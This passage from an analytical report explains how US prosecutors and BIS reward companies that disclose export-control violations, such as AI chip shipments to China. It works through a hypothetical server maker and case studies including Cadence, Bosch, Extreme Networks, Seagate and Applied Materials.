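Remediation includes disciplining the people responsible and preserving business records, including messages on apps that delete them automatically (LexBlog). The company must also show that it recognises how serious the misconduct was and has reduced the risk of a repeat. Much of the work that earns credit from OEE should also count here.

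A company that receives a declination must still disgorge, or give up, its profit from the violation. If the server maker earned $2 million on the $10 million order, it would owe $2 million, though it might not have to pay all of that on top of its BIS fine. When NSD declined to prosecute Bosch in June 2026, it required the company to disgorge about $11.4 million but let it credit part of that sum towards its fine, according to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

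### Aggravating circumstances

A company can do everything right after it finds a crime and still lose the promise of a declination because of the crime itself. The CEP lists these aggravating circumstances:

- the nature and seriousness of the offence;
- how egregious the misconduct was, or how widespread within the company;
- the severity of the harm;
- the company's criminal record.

The department made the last of these stricter in 2026. The Criminal Division used to count only criminal cases from the past five years that involved similar misconduct. Prosecutors now count any criminal conviction or resolution from the past five years, and older ones if the same entity engaged in similar misconduct. Because the policy refers to criminal cases, a past civil settlement with BIS should not count, although BIS could hold it against the company.

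A company with an aggravating circumstance is no longer guaranteed a declination, but prosecutors can still grant one case by case. Their decision depends largely on how they judge seriousness, which the CEP does not explain.

The server maker has a good argument that the misconduct was not widespread, since one manager released one batch, and it has no criminal record. But Congress and BIS restrict advanced AI chips because they could help China's military, so the department could treat almost any wilful shipment of them to China as a serious offence. It could also find that the same shipment caused severe harm, which would be a second aggravating circumstance.

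### Near misses

A company that narrowly fails to qualify for a declination can still get a non-prosecution agreement under the second tier of the CEP, which covers what the department calls "near misses". The company must have reported in good faith, cooperated fully and remediated in time. It falls into this tier if its report did not meet every test for a voluntary self-disclosure, if aggravating circumstances warrant a criminal resolution, or both.

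For a near miss, prosecutors "shall" offer a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years and not require an independent compliance monitor, an outside expert who checks on the company at its expense. They also cut the fine by 50 to 75 percent from the low end of the range in the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal courts use to work out criminal penalties. If the low end were $8 million, the company would pay $2 million to $4 million. Companies cannot get these terms if the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or, in general, if there are several of them, so a server maker with two aggravating circumstances could miss out on this tier too.

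The Criminal Division's 2025 policy gave near misses the full 75 percent reduction, which would leave a $2 million fine in this example. The new range makes the outcome less certain and weakens the incentive to report. Prosecutors can choose to take up to 50 percent off the fine of a company that qualifies for neither tier. At worst, a near miss pays the same fine as a company that never came forward but cooperated very well once prosecutors found it. The near miss would still have a better claim to a non-prosecution agreement and to avoiding a monitor.

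According to WilmerHale, another difficulty is that a company expecting only a near miss has to tell the department about conduct that the department might never have discovered and that the company might have been able to defend as non-criminal. A company with a plausible argument that its manager misunderstood the rules may be reluctant to give up that argument for a reduced fine.

#### Extreme Networks

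NSD reached its first near-miss agreement on 27 October 2026, with the networking company Extreme Networks. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for a Russian manufacturer of anti-aircraft missile systems between March 2018 and March 2022. Employees in Russia hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff.

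A whistleblower reported some of this to Extreme Networks in April 2022. The company investigated with outside lawyers, then reopened and widened the investigation when more allegations arrived several months later. The investigation was still going on in October 2022 when a journalist contacted the company with evidence that the employees might have acted wilfully. The company disclosed the matter to NSD a few days before the journalist's article appeared.

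NSD considered this too late for a declination because the company had acted in anticipation of imminent press coverage. It still gave the company significant credit for investigating incomplete allegations in good faith. It also took into account the nearly 400,000 documents the company produced, the closure of the Russian subsidiary, and the small scale of the misconduct, which involved a few employees and less than $500,000 in sales.

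Extreme Networks agreed to pay a fine of about $488,000 and forfeit the same amount. The forfeiture is close to the company's revenue from the sales, whereas under a declination it would normally give up only the profit. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Treasury Department's sanctions office, bringing the total to more than five times what it earned from the sales.

The agreement runs for three years, although near misses are supposed to get shorter ones. The difference is small, but this was the department's first use of the near-miss terms, so other companies may reasonably wonder how firmly NSD will keep to the rest of them.

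The server maker can learn from Extreme Networks' timing. Extreme Networks did not ignore the first report, but it might have avoided the fine if it had told NSD about the report in the spring or summer of 2022, before the journalist called. The drawback of disclosing that early was that the allegations were incomplete and might have come to nothing. But the company had to disclose anyway, with a few days' notice and on worse terms.

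### Whether national security cases need their own policy

The department wants a uniform policy so that companies know what they will get for coming forward, whichever prosecutors handle the case. Uniformity matters in diversion cases because one scheme can involve several crimes. The Extreme Networks case, for example, included false export filings and smuggling as well as sanctions violations. When each office had its own policy, a company could not always tell which one would apply, and might choose an office for its leniency. Now the same terms apply at NSD, the Criminal Division and all 93 US attorneys' offices.

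Fagell and colleagues doubt that the new policy will change NSD's decisions much. The department has promised to treat disclosures consistently, but it has not claimed that all corporate crimes are equally serious. NSD could apply the same four conditions as the rest of the department and still find an aggravating circumstance in most export cases, simply because they concern national security. It might even become less sympathetic, because under its own policy it compared export violations with each other, and under a department-wide policy it may compare them with ordinary fraud.

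NSD's older policies gave brief examples of aggravating factors that pose a heightened threat to national security. NSD never explained how it weighed these factors, but exporters could see from the examples what to worry about. The examples now appear only in a document that the department has replaced. The new policy's written terms are more generous to exporters, but exporters now have less guidance on which cases are too serious for a declination.

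Fagell and colleagues made these criticisms in April 2026, before NSD had applied the policy to anyone. They predicted a stalemate in which companies would wait to see declinations in ordinary, for-profit export cases, while NSD could not issue any until companies disclosed. The Bosch declination two months later partly broke that stalemate, since Bosch had made millions selling to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster sees the Bosch and Extreme Networks cases together as a sign that the administration is increasingly willing to settle with companies that disclose, even when national security is at stake.

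That seems right for exporters in general, but it is harder to apply to AI chips. Bosch sold sensors and software, and the department attributed its violations largely to compliance staff who were ill-equipped to advise on a complicated rule. Extreme Networks sold to a more concerning customer, and its employees concealed this, but a single order of AI servers can be worth 20 times as much as those sales.

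The single policy may also have ended a useful experiment in faster decisions. In February 2026 the US attorney's office in Manhattan announced a programme for financial crimes under which a company could receive a conditional declination letter within two to three weeks of disclosing. Cleary Gottlieb think the CEP probably supersedes that programme. Under the CEP, the department encourages prosecutors to tell a company whether it qualifies "as soon as practicable", but sets no deadline. Extreme Networks waited four years between its disclosure and its agreement.

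NSD could answer much of the criticism without seeking to restore its own policy. It could publish a new list of the facts it considers aggravating in export cases, and say whether a wilful shipment of advanced chips to China is serious enough by itself to rule out a guaranteed declination. Even an unfavourable answer would help a chip seller compare the near-miss terms with the risk of not disclosing.

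## What cooperation earns a company that did not disclose

The server maker could also keep quiet about the second batch. If a subpoena arrives four months later, the company can no longer get the promise of a declination or the near-miss terms, because both require a company to have reported itself. It can still cooperate, and the third tier of the CEP sets out the benefits of doing so.

### The third tier

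Prosecutors promise very little in the third tier. They choose the form and length of the resolution, what compliance work the company must do and how much it pays, according to Pillsbury's *DOJ New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The only fixed number is the maximum reduction in the fine, which is 50 percent. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) explains that prosecutors also decide whether the company needs a monitor. A declination is still possible under other Justice Department policies, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), but the company would have to persuade prosecutors to grant one.

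The value of a percentage reduction depends on the figure prosecutors apply it to. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, the model for the CEP, the Department of Justice presumed that it would apply the reduction to the low end of the Sentencing Guidelines range if a company had cooperated fully and fixed its problems in time. For other companies, prosecutors chose a starting point based on the facts, including any past offences. If the range ran from $10 million to $20 million, a company with the best terms, 50 percent off the low end, would pay $5 million, while one that got 20 percent off the high end would pay $16 million.

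Export control cases do not fit this scheme well, because the Guidelines' formula for fining companies does not cover the main export control offences. Prosecutors and the chip-design company Cadence Design Systems acknowledged this in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). They relied instead on general sentencing law, which allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain from a crime. That can be far more than ECRA's $1 million per violation. Prosecutors then applied Cadence's reduction to this maximum.

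NSD may still be calculating fines this way under the CEP. Extreme Networks' fine equaled the sum it forfeited. If that sum was its gross gain, the fine equals twice the gain less 50 percent.

### What prosecutors count as cooperation

A company starts with no cooperation credit and earns it through specific actions. The Department of Justice defined what it expects in the 2025 policy, and the definitions are substantively the same in the CEP, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

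Prosecutors want to know where each fact came from. The server maker would have to identify the employee who raised concerns and the email or other source that shows they did, rather than report only that "the sales team had concerns". It would also have to update prosecutors as its investigation went on.

The company must volunteer relevant facts to prosecutors. If it knows of evidence that someone else holds, such as a freight company's delivery records, it should tell prosecutors where to find it.

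Much of the evidence in a diversion case is likely to be abroad. Prosecutors expect the company to produce overseas documents, explain where it found them and who wrote them, and translate them on request. If foreign law restricts producing them, the company has to prove it and suggest a lawful alternative. Prosecutors also expect it to make current and former staff available for interviews, including those overseas where possible, although individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves.

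A company with no rules on messaging apps may lose credit for remediation, and it may also be unable to produce the messages its staff sent from personal phones to arrange the shipment.

Prosecutors consider the scope, quality, impact and timing of a company's cooperation, among other things. A company that cooperates slowly at first may receive less credit even if it eventually hands over everything.

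### Non-prosecution agreements, deferred prosecutions and guilty pleas

Companies rarely take these cases to trial. Cleary Gottlieb's *A Playbook for Corporate DOJ Investigations* cites a count of 3,485 corporate prosecutions from 1992 to 2019, of which 29 went to a verdict. In practice, then, nearly every company is negotiating over what kind of settlement it can get.

The mildest of the three main forms is the non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file no charge but the company typically admits the facts. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a public criminal charge but put the case on hold. If the company keeps its promises, they drop the charge and it avoids a conviction. If it breaks the agreement, they can resume the case and use its admissions as evidence.

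A guilty plea produces a conviction, and a judge imposes the sentence. Many of the other terms can be the same in all three forms, including a fine, regular compliance reports and a monitor. The plea is more dangerous for an exporter because BIS can deny a convicted company's export privileges for up to 10 years.

Government agencies may also debar a company, which means refusing to give it new contracts. A plea agreement does not necessarily prevent this. Cadence's does not bind other agencies, and prosecutors promised only that they would tell those agencies about its cooperation if Cadence asked. A chip seller with large government customers would need to approach those agencies separately.

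### Cadence Design Systems

#### A customer on a military campus

Cadence, based in San Jose, California, sells software and hardware for designing and testing chips. Between 2015 and 2020, its Chinese subsidiary supplied about $45.3 million of these tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The customer was really the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission leads. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using US components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive simulation.

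The tools were only lightly controlled, but Cadence needed licences because of who the buyer was, and it had plenty of evidence of the buyer's identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes equipment installed on the university's campus, customer contacts with university email addresses, and a technician who called the site a "military based campus". The street address in Cadence's customer database did not exist, but it closely resembled a real address on the campus.

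Some of the Chinese staff hid the connection. Three months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Until 2019 Cadence had a single export control officer, who had emailed staff on the day of the listing to warn that sales to the university would need licences.

Managers outside the Chinese subsidiary also missed warnings. In 2017 a regional vice-president told a more senior colleague that the customer was the design arm of a Chinese supercomputer maker, and the colleague replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs." In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance vice-president suggested relying on the customer's payment history instead. Cadence then exported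 another $15.6 million of tools to the customer.

BIS alleged 61 violations, 56 of them sales and loans to the university. For those 56, it relied on "reason to know", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. Prosecutors had to show wilfulness, and Cadence admitted that its subsidiary knew who the customer was and wilfully exported to it. Reason to know would have been easier to prove than wilfulness, but Cadence settled, so no judge ruled on BIS's theory.

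#### Five months in which to report

A change in BIS's rules on military customers prompted Cadence to review its Chinese accounts in mid-2020. Its compliance staff found no public record that the customer existed, but they found the university email addresses and the equipment on campus. Cadence ended the relationship around 10 September 2020.

Cadence could have disclosed to BIS and NSD at that point, but instead it agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with close ties to the university. It confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity and obtained written assurances about how Phytium would use the tools. But its staff described Phytium and the university as "the same customer". Some of the software and technology it transferred had also already been exported unlawfully, so transferring those items violated General Prohibition Ten.

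Cadence began the internal investigation for which it later earned credit only after BIS sent it a subpoena in February 2021. It stopped dealing with Phytium at the end of March and received a grand jury subpoena in November 2023. Prosecutors gave it no disclosure credit because it had not voluntarily reported the conduct to NSD in time.

#### Why the reduction was only 20 percent

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The two sides put the gross gain at $45.3 million, so the maximum fine was about $90.6 million. Prosecutors took off 20 percent, or $18.1 million, leaving a fine of $72.5 million.

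Cadence earned the reduction by identifying important documents, including unfavourable ones, presenting its findings, agreeing to pause the limitation period and bringing a foreign-based employee to the United States for an interview. It also hired experienced compliance staff and improved its training and customer screening. It lost credit because it did not obtain certain employee communications proactively or arrange interviews with certain employees in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

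Those gaps should worry a chip seller whose sales staff are overseas. Cadence handed over records it had collected outside China, but most of the people who knew about the customer worked in China. A company in that position has to start looking for lawful ways to obtain messages and reach witnesses as soon as it suspects a crime.

The way the two sides calculated the gain also hurt Cadence. They used revenue and market value, not profit, and included equipment Cadence had lent to the customer. BIS valued the loans at about $9.9 million, more than a fifth of the $45.3 million total. Cadence also had to forfeit the full amount of the gain.

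Cadence's plea agreement carries three years of probation, which prosecutors can ask to extend by up to a year. The company must report to them annually on its compliance programme, and its chief executive or another senior officer must certify at the end that the programme meets the agreed standard. Because of the improvements to the programme and the annual reports, prosecutors did not require a monitor.

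During probation, Cadence must also promptly tell prosecutors about any evidence of further criminal export violations. A company normally cannot earn voluntary disclosure credit for something it already has to report to the department, so Cadence probably can no longer get a declination for any new violation it finds in that period. BIS, by contrast, ordered two audits of Cadence's export compliance but allowed the company to voluntarily disclose violations that the audits uncover.

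### How the agencies credited each other's fines

BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million on Cadence, its largest stand-alone corporate penalty in more than two years, according to Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action for Reason to Know* (2025). The criminal fine and forfeiture brought the total to about $213 million. Cadence had to pay about $140.6 million because each agency credited the company's payments to the other.

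BIS suspended half of its penalty against Cadence, $47,656,000, until the company paid the Justice Department, and then counted that half as paid. Prosecutors deducted about $24.8 million from the criminal fine for Cadence's payment to BIS. Each agency therefore received $47,656,000 in fines. Neither agency credited the forfeiture, which Cadence paid in addition to the fines. If Cadence failed to pay one agency, it would owe the other the amount that had been credited.

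This reflects a general Justice Department policy, which lawyers call the policy against "piling on". Under section 1-12.100 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook, prosecutors should coordinate with other agencies and consider what a company is paying those agencies for the same misconduct, so that the total is fair. Prosecutors can still insist on separate penalties. They may also consider how promptly the company disclosed the misconduct and how well it cooperated with the department, so a company that has been frank only with BIS cannot rely on full credit.

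BIS's penalty guidelines include a similar factor, which lets OEE consider other agencies' enforcement action over the same conduct, including whether OEE's own settlement is part of a wider one. In the Cadence order, BIS said it had considered the company's agreement with the Justice Department.

Crediting reduces the value of cooperating with prosecutors. After crediting, Cadence's two fines totaled $95,312,000, the same as BIS's penalty alone. Without the prosecutors' 20 percent reduction, the criminal fine would have been $90.6 million, still less than BIS's penalty, so Cadence would have paid the same total under the same approach to crediting. The agencies negotiated together and might have chosen other figures, but the reduction appears to have saved Cadence little or nothing.

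The server maker would face the same problem. If it did not disclose its $10 million sale, BIS could seek up to $20 million in an egregious case. Even if prosecutors halved a $20 million criminal fine and the agencies credited one payment against the other, the company would still owe $20 million in total unless BIS reduced its penalty too. The company would therefore have to earn reductions from both prosecutors and BIS, which decides for itself whether cooperation was exceptional.

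### What an earlier disclosure might have saved

The following estimate assumes that Cadence had reported to both agencies in autumn 2020 and that today's policies had applied then. It also assumes that BIS's actual penalty was close to the statutory maximum, that disclosure would have halved it, and that the agencies would again have counted overlapping fines only once.

| | Actual terms | Estimate for a near miss | Estimate for a declination |
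|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine before credit | $72.5 million | $22.7 million to $45.3 million | None |
| BIS penalty before credit | $95.3 million | Up to $47.7 million | Up to $47.7 million |
| Forfeiture or disgorgement | $45.3 million | $45.3 million | Profit only |
| Total after credit | $140.6 million | About $93 million | Below $93 million |
| Criminal outcome | Guilty plea | Non-prosecution agreement | No charge |

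On these assumptions, disclosure would have saved Cadence at least $47 million and a guilty plea. Most of that $47 million comes from BIS's lower ceiling. A declination would have been hard to get, because the buyer was a military university and the sales had gone on for five years. Prosecutors might have found several aggravating circumstances and refused the near-miss terms as well. But if Cadence had disclosed in September 2020, it would have had little reason to go ahead with the Phytium transfers, which prosecutors cited as one reason the offence was serious.

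Cadence might have saved about as much by acting on the credit manager's warning in April 2020. It exported $15.6 million of tools after the warning, about a third of the total value. Each dollar of those exports added roughly two dollars to BIS's maximum penalty and one dollar to the forfeiture, or about $47 million in all.

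## What companies have paid with and without disclosure

The estimate of what Cadence might have saved assumes that the policies work as written. Bosch's case is a better test of that assumption because the company disclosed to both BIS and NSD, and both have since closed its case under their current policies. Other settlements show how BIS has treated companies that did and didn't disclose, but their violations differ too much for a clean comparison.

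### Bosch

#### A licence rule based on factory machines

Bosch has more than 400,000 employees and had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024. Two of its German subsidiaries sold to Huawei, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2019. Bosch Sensortec supplied motion and pressure sensors for phones, wearable devices and cars, and ETAS supplied car software.

In August 2020 BIS widened its controls on foreign-made goods for Huawei. A seller needed a licence if the factory's major equipment was a direct product of certain US technology or software. A German sensor with no American parts could therefore need a US licence because of the machine that made it. Nine of the 11 sensor models in the case had components that Bosch made on such machines, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH*. The other two contained a chip from a contract manufacturer that used similar equipment.

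Bosch's compliance staff misread the rule. On 25 August 2020 an employee in Germany told Bosch Sensortec's management by email that the rule did not affect products with less than 25 percent US content, unless that content fell in certain categories. The employee had confused the new rule with an older one that depends on a product's share of US content. Staff at ETAS received mistaken advice that the rule covered only physical goods, not software.

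Bosch had few people who could have corrected these errors. Its US export control team consisted mainly of two employees, one of whom also worked on customs and tariffs.

#### Four years of warnings

Suppliers began to contradict the email almost immediately. On 2 September 2020, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch Sensortec wrote to explain the new rule. Bosch Sensortec replied that it was complying. The supplier answered that this did not address the Huawei rule, and that Bosch Sensortec should assume it might be unlawful to send Huawei anything the supplier had worked on. Bosch Sensortec's purchasing staff took no further action.

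That same month, a compliance employee in the United States asked Bosch's businesses for details of the equipment used to make the products they sold to Huawei. Bosch Sensortec's head of finance and operations answered that its products were not affected. There was a global chip shortage, and he was "looking for every minute I can spare the team". BIS believes full answers would probably have exposed the mistake.

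In February 2021, the maker of the factory machines asked Bosch to certify that it would not use them to make products for Huawei. A compliance employee in Germany correctly advised colleagues not to sign unless they could ensure this. The executive then sent those colleagues the old email, and they signed.

In May 2023 an employee forwarded more accurate guidance to Bosch Sensortec's managers. The managing director passed it to the executive and said to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you". The executive met the employee in person, and BIS found no evidence that anyone followed up on the guidance afterwards. A month later a prospective supplier refused to let Bosch Sensortec sell its products to Huawei without authorisation, citing the $300 million penalty BIS had just imposed on the hard disk drive maker Seagate. A compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's internal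 policy, and the managing director decided the supplier was unsuitable.

Bosch had an internal block on Huawei orders, but compliance staff in Germany kept releasing sensor orders because they trusted the 2020 email. BIS charged Bosch with 109 violations for unlicensed sales worth $72,369,361 between September 2020 and September 2024. Of these sales, 103 were of sensors, worth $70.4 million, and six were of software, worth $1.9 million. Bosch knew that Huawei was the end user, and the rule required no other knowledge.

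#### A penalty of half the sales

When Bosch identified the problem, it stopped the sales, hired outside lawyers and disclosed to both agencies. In June 2026 it agreed to a BIS penalty of $36,184,680, which is half the transaction value to the nearest dollar. Half the transaction value is also the maximum base penalty for a company that discloses a non-egregious violation.

The caps that BIS removed in September 2024 would have limited the base penalty to $125,000 for each of the 109 violations, or about $13.6 million in total. Bosch paid more than two and a half times that. It made nearly all of the sales while the caps were in force, but BIS settled the case under the procedures that applied in 2026.

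BIS did not publish its calculation. The simplest explanation is that it considered the case non-egregious, started at the ceiling and saw no reason, on balance, to go lower. It might instead have considered the case egregious and reduced the penalty from a higher starting figure. If the simpler explanation is right, disclosure lowered the ceiling, but Bosch's cooperation and remedial work either did not reduce the penalty further or were offset by the ignored warnings.

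Disclosure still benefited Bosch. If it had not disclosed the violations and BIS had found them, the maximum penalty would have been $72.4 million for a non-egregious case and at least twice that for an egregious one. Peters presented the settlement both as a warning to take compliance seriously and as an example of the benefits of disclosure (BIS (2026)).

#### The declination and the double-counted credit

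NSD declined to prosecute Bosch on condition that it disgorge its pre-tax profit of $11,430,098. According to Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026), prosecutors cited the timely disclosure, Bosch's cooperation, the 66 people it had added to its compliance staff, and the BIS penalty, which they considered an adequate remedy. They found no aggravating circumstances, even though the sales had continued for four years. Prosecutors can reopen the case if new information changes their assessment.

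The declination's value to Bosch is hard to estimate. Prosecutors would have had to prove wilfulness, and Bosch could have argued that its own compliance staff had told managers the sales were lawful. The ignored warnings and the May 2023 emails would have made that defence harder. A server maker whose manager knowingly released goods for China could not use that defence, so a declination would be worth more to it and probably harder to get.

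The disgorgement did not increase Bosch's total bill, because each agency gave credit for money paid to the other:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid to the Commerce Department | $32,583,651 |
| Paid to the Justice Department and credited by BIS | $3,601,029 |
| Total cash | $36,184,680 |

The remaining $7,829,069 of the disgorgement required no separate payment. Some summaries get the total wrong, including Mondaq's *Bosch Agrees to Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS for Unauthorized Shipments*, which arrives at roughly $39.8 million by adding the $3.6 million to a BIS penalty that already includes it.

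Bosch paid about 3.2 times its profit from the sales to Huawei. Even though it disclosed the sales and received a declination, it ended up almost $25 million worse off than if it had never made them.

### Other companies that disclosed

#### GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker based in New York State, got a much better result. It often ships chips straight to a packaging firm that the customer has chosen. In 2020 one customer asked it to use SJ Semiconductor in China. Staff setting up the order entered the customer, instead of SJ Semiconductor, as the recipient.

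BIS put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List that December. GlobalFoundries' screening software then blocked another customer's shipments to the firm until they were licensed, but it missed the first customer's, even though SJ Semiconductor's name was in the address field every time. GlobalFoundries made 74 unlicensed shipments worth $17,101,679 and reported them in two disclosures in 2023, according to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024).

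GlobalFoundries paid a penalty of $500,000 (BIS 2024), about 3 percent of the transaction value. The current guidelines would have allowed a base penalty of up to $8.6 million, and the old caps about $3.8 million, based on the value of each shipment. BIS went far below both limits because the case involved one clerical error and BIS had already licensed GlobalFoundries to make similar shipments to the same firm, so it would probably have licensed these too.

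#### Exyte and Integra

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary arranged 13 transfers of flowmeters and other basic equipment to a SMIC factory in Beijing. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values the equipment at $2,850,030, so the penalty was 52.6 percent of the transaction value. The ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case is half the transaction value, and Exyte paid $74,985 more than that. BIS did not explain the difference. Aggravating factors may have raised the penalty, or BIS may have considered the case egregious and reduced a larger figure.

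Integra Technologies disclosed that it had sent transistors and related products to Russian users. It paid $3.3 million in December 2024, just under half the shipments' value of $6.67 million, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

#### Teledyne FLIR

Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, settled 19 charges for $1 million in February 2026. Nine came from miscalculating how much controlled US content its Swedish-made cameras contained. The company learned of these mistakes through a 2018 review and then disclosed them. Another eight concerned exports to a Hong Kong address that BIS had added to the Entity List in June 2024. The company had asked its screening software vendor whether the software would catch such addresses, and the vendor said it was working on the issue. An employee noticed one of the transactions in February 2025, and the company disclosed the exports soon afterwards.

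The most serious charge was evasion. In 2018 the company, then called FLIR, agreed with a Chinese drone maker on a fee meant partly to push US content below 25 percent of a camera's value, so that the camera would escape US controls. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* describes disclosures of the calculation mistakes and the Hong Kong exports, but no disclosure of the evasion. Teledyne bought FLIR in 2021, so some of the conduct covered by the settlement predated its ownership.

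BIS did not give a total transaction value, so the penalty can't be expressed as a share of sales. But the statutory maximum for 19 violations was at least $7.1 million, so the company paid at most about 14 percent of it. FLIR had already settled with BIS for $307,922 in 2021, after disclosing an egregious violation involving misrepresentations to government agencies (BIS (2021)). BIS still accepted a fairly small penalty in 2026.

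### Two companies that did not disclose

#### Seagate

Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million foreign-made hard disk drives, worth about $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021. The sales fell under the same licence rule that Bosch misread. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, undergo several years of audits and accept a five-year suspended denial order, as WTTL's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations* reported.

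Seagate kept selling drives to Huawei after its two main rivals had stopped. It also extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit and signed a long-term agreement to sell it over 5 million drives. BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit from the sales.

Seagate's fine was about 27 percent of the transaction value. BIS presumably considered the case egregious, because the old caps would otherwise have limited the base penalty to $250,000 for each of the 429 violations, or about $107 million. The fine was less than a seventh of the statutory maximum of about $2.2 billion.

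#### Applied Materials

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which chip factories use to alter the electrical properties of silicon. On 25 September 2020 BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC. The company had already been planning to finish some of its machines in South Korea, and the next day a managing director told employees they needed to go into "hyper drive" on that plan.

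The company partly built the machines in Massachusetts, shipped them to South Korea with the remaining parts, finished and tested them there, and sent them to SMIC. Its compliance group believed that this work "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products outside US control. Substantial transformation is a customs test that doesn't appear in the EAR. The group based a checklist on that test and overrode blocks on SMIC shipments that passed. Meanwhile the company applied to BIS for licences to ship directly to SMIC and worried that foreign rivals would take the business while it waited.

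BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 56 violations involving equipment worth $126,250,150. The penalty was $252,500,300, the statutory maximum of twice the equipment's value. Unlike the Bosch and Exyte settlements, this one does not mention a voluntary self-disclosure. According to BIS, the people responsible for the shipments had left the company by the time of the settlement, but that evidently did not reduce the penalty.

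BIS also imposed a three-year suspended denial order on Applied Materials. The company earned about 90 percent of its revenue overseas at the time of the violations, so it has a strong reason to pay on time and complete its audits. Bosch, Exyte and Teledyne FLIR, which all disclosed, received neither a suspended denial order nor compulsory audits. Avoiding these conditions may be a benefit of disclosure that does not show up in a comparison of fines.

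### The penalties side by side

| Company and settlement date | Disclosed? | Transaction value | BIS penalty | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 2.9% |
| Integra, December 2024 | Yes | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte, December 2025 | Yes | $2.9 million | $1.5 million | 52.6% |
| Teledyne FLIR, February 2026 | In part | Not published | $1.0 million | Unknown |
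| Bosch, June 2026 | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Seagate, April 2023 | No | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | No | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |

The four companies that disclosed and whose percentages are known paid an average of 39 percent of their transaction value, compared with 114 percent for the two that did not disclose. But dividing each group's total penalties by its total transaction value gives 42 percent for the companies that disclosed and 45 percent for the others. The gap almost disappears because Seagate, which did not disclose, had very large sales and a low percentage. With so few cases, the choice of method can easily produce either result.

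### Why disclosure explains only part of the gap

#### Gravity and knowledge

Bosch and Applied Materials are the most obvious pair to compare because both misread a rule about foreign-made goods and released orders that their own systems had blocked, and they settled four months apart. Applied Materials paid four times as much in penalties per dollar of sales.

Disclosure explains only part of that difference, because it only halves the maximum base penalty. If Applied Materials had disclosed and BIS had still considered its case egregious, its base penalty could have been up to $126 million, or 100 percent of the transaction value. Disclosure alone would probably not have reduced the penalty to Bosch's 50 percent.

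BIS had reasons to treat Applied Materials more harshly than Bosch. It had warned Applied Materials directly, whereas Bosch received warnings from suppliers and its own staff. Applied Materials then expanded facilities in South Korea to keep supplying chipmaking equipment to one restricted customer. Bosch kept selling consumer and automotive products that BIS might have licensed, since BIS reviewed some applications for Huawei case by case.

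Companies that disclose may also already differ from those that don't in ways that affect penalties. A company that made a clerical error and has a good compliance programme has less to fear from telling BIS than one whose executives pushed prohibited sales through. Some of the difference in penalties would then exist even if BIS gave no credit for disclosure.

#### Changes in policy over time

Seagate and Bosch broke the same rule by selling to the same customer. Bosch disclosed its sales and paid a penalty of 50 percent of their value, almost twice the share that Seagate paid without disclosing. If a company disclosed sales like Seagate's today and BIS applied Bosch's percentage, the company would owe about $550 million, $250 million more than Seagate paid.

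Between the two settlements, BIS removed the caps and a new administration took over its enforcement programme. BIS now promotes large fines as a sign of success. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* contrasts $108 million in administrative penalties in calendar year 2025 with $10 million the year before. The two most recent large cases without disclosure, Cadence and Applied Materials, both ended in penalties about twice the value of the sales to the restricted customer. Those cases are probably a better guide for a chip seller today than Seagate's.

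#### Cases that never become public

The table makes disclosure look more expensive than it usually is, because published settlements leave out most disclosures. BIS ends most of these cases with warning or no-action letters, which it does not normally publish. GlobalFoundries, Exyte and Bosch are among the minority that disclosed and still paid. If BIS fined 3 of every 100 companies that disclosed, each for half its transaction value, and all 100 cases were the same size, the average penalty across the 100 would be 1.5 percent of transaction value.

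The table also makes not disclosing look more expensive than it usually is, because it leaves out violations that the government never found and those that BIS found itself and closed with a warning. Nobody outside the companies knows how many violations go undiscovered, so published cases can't show whether disclosure is cheaper on average. They do show that a company can pay tens of millions of dollars after disclosing, and that a company that BIS catches can pay far more.

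BIS also pursues small sellers. It brought a case against Coastal PVA Technology over cleaning brushes and related products worth $400,088 that reached two SMIC companies through distributors (Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026)). Coastal gave its explanation only after BIS inquired, according to Kharon.

### What is known about the number of disclosures

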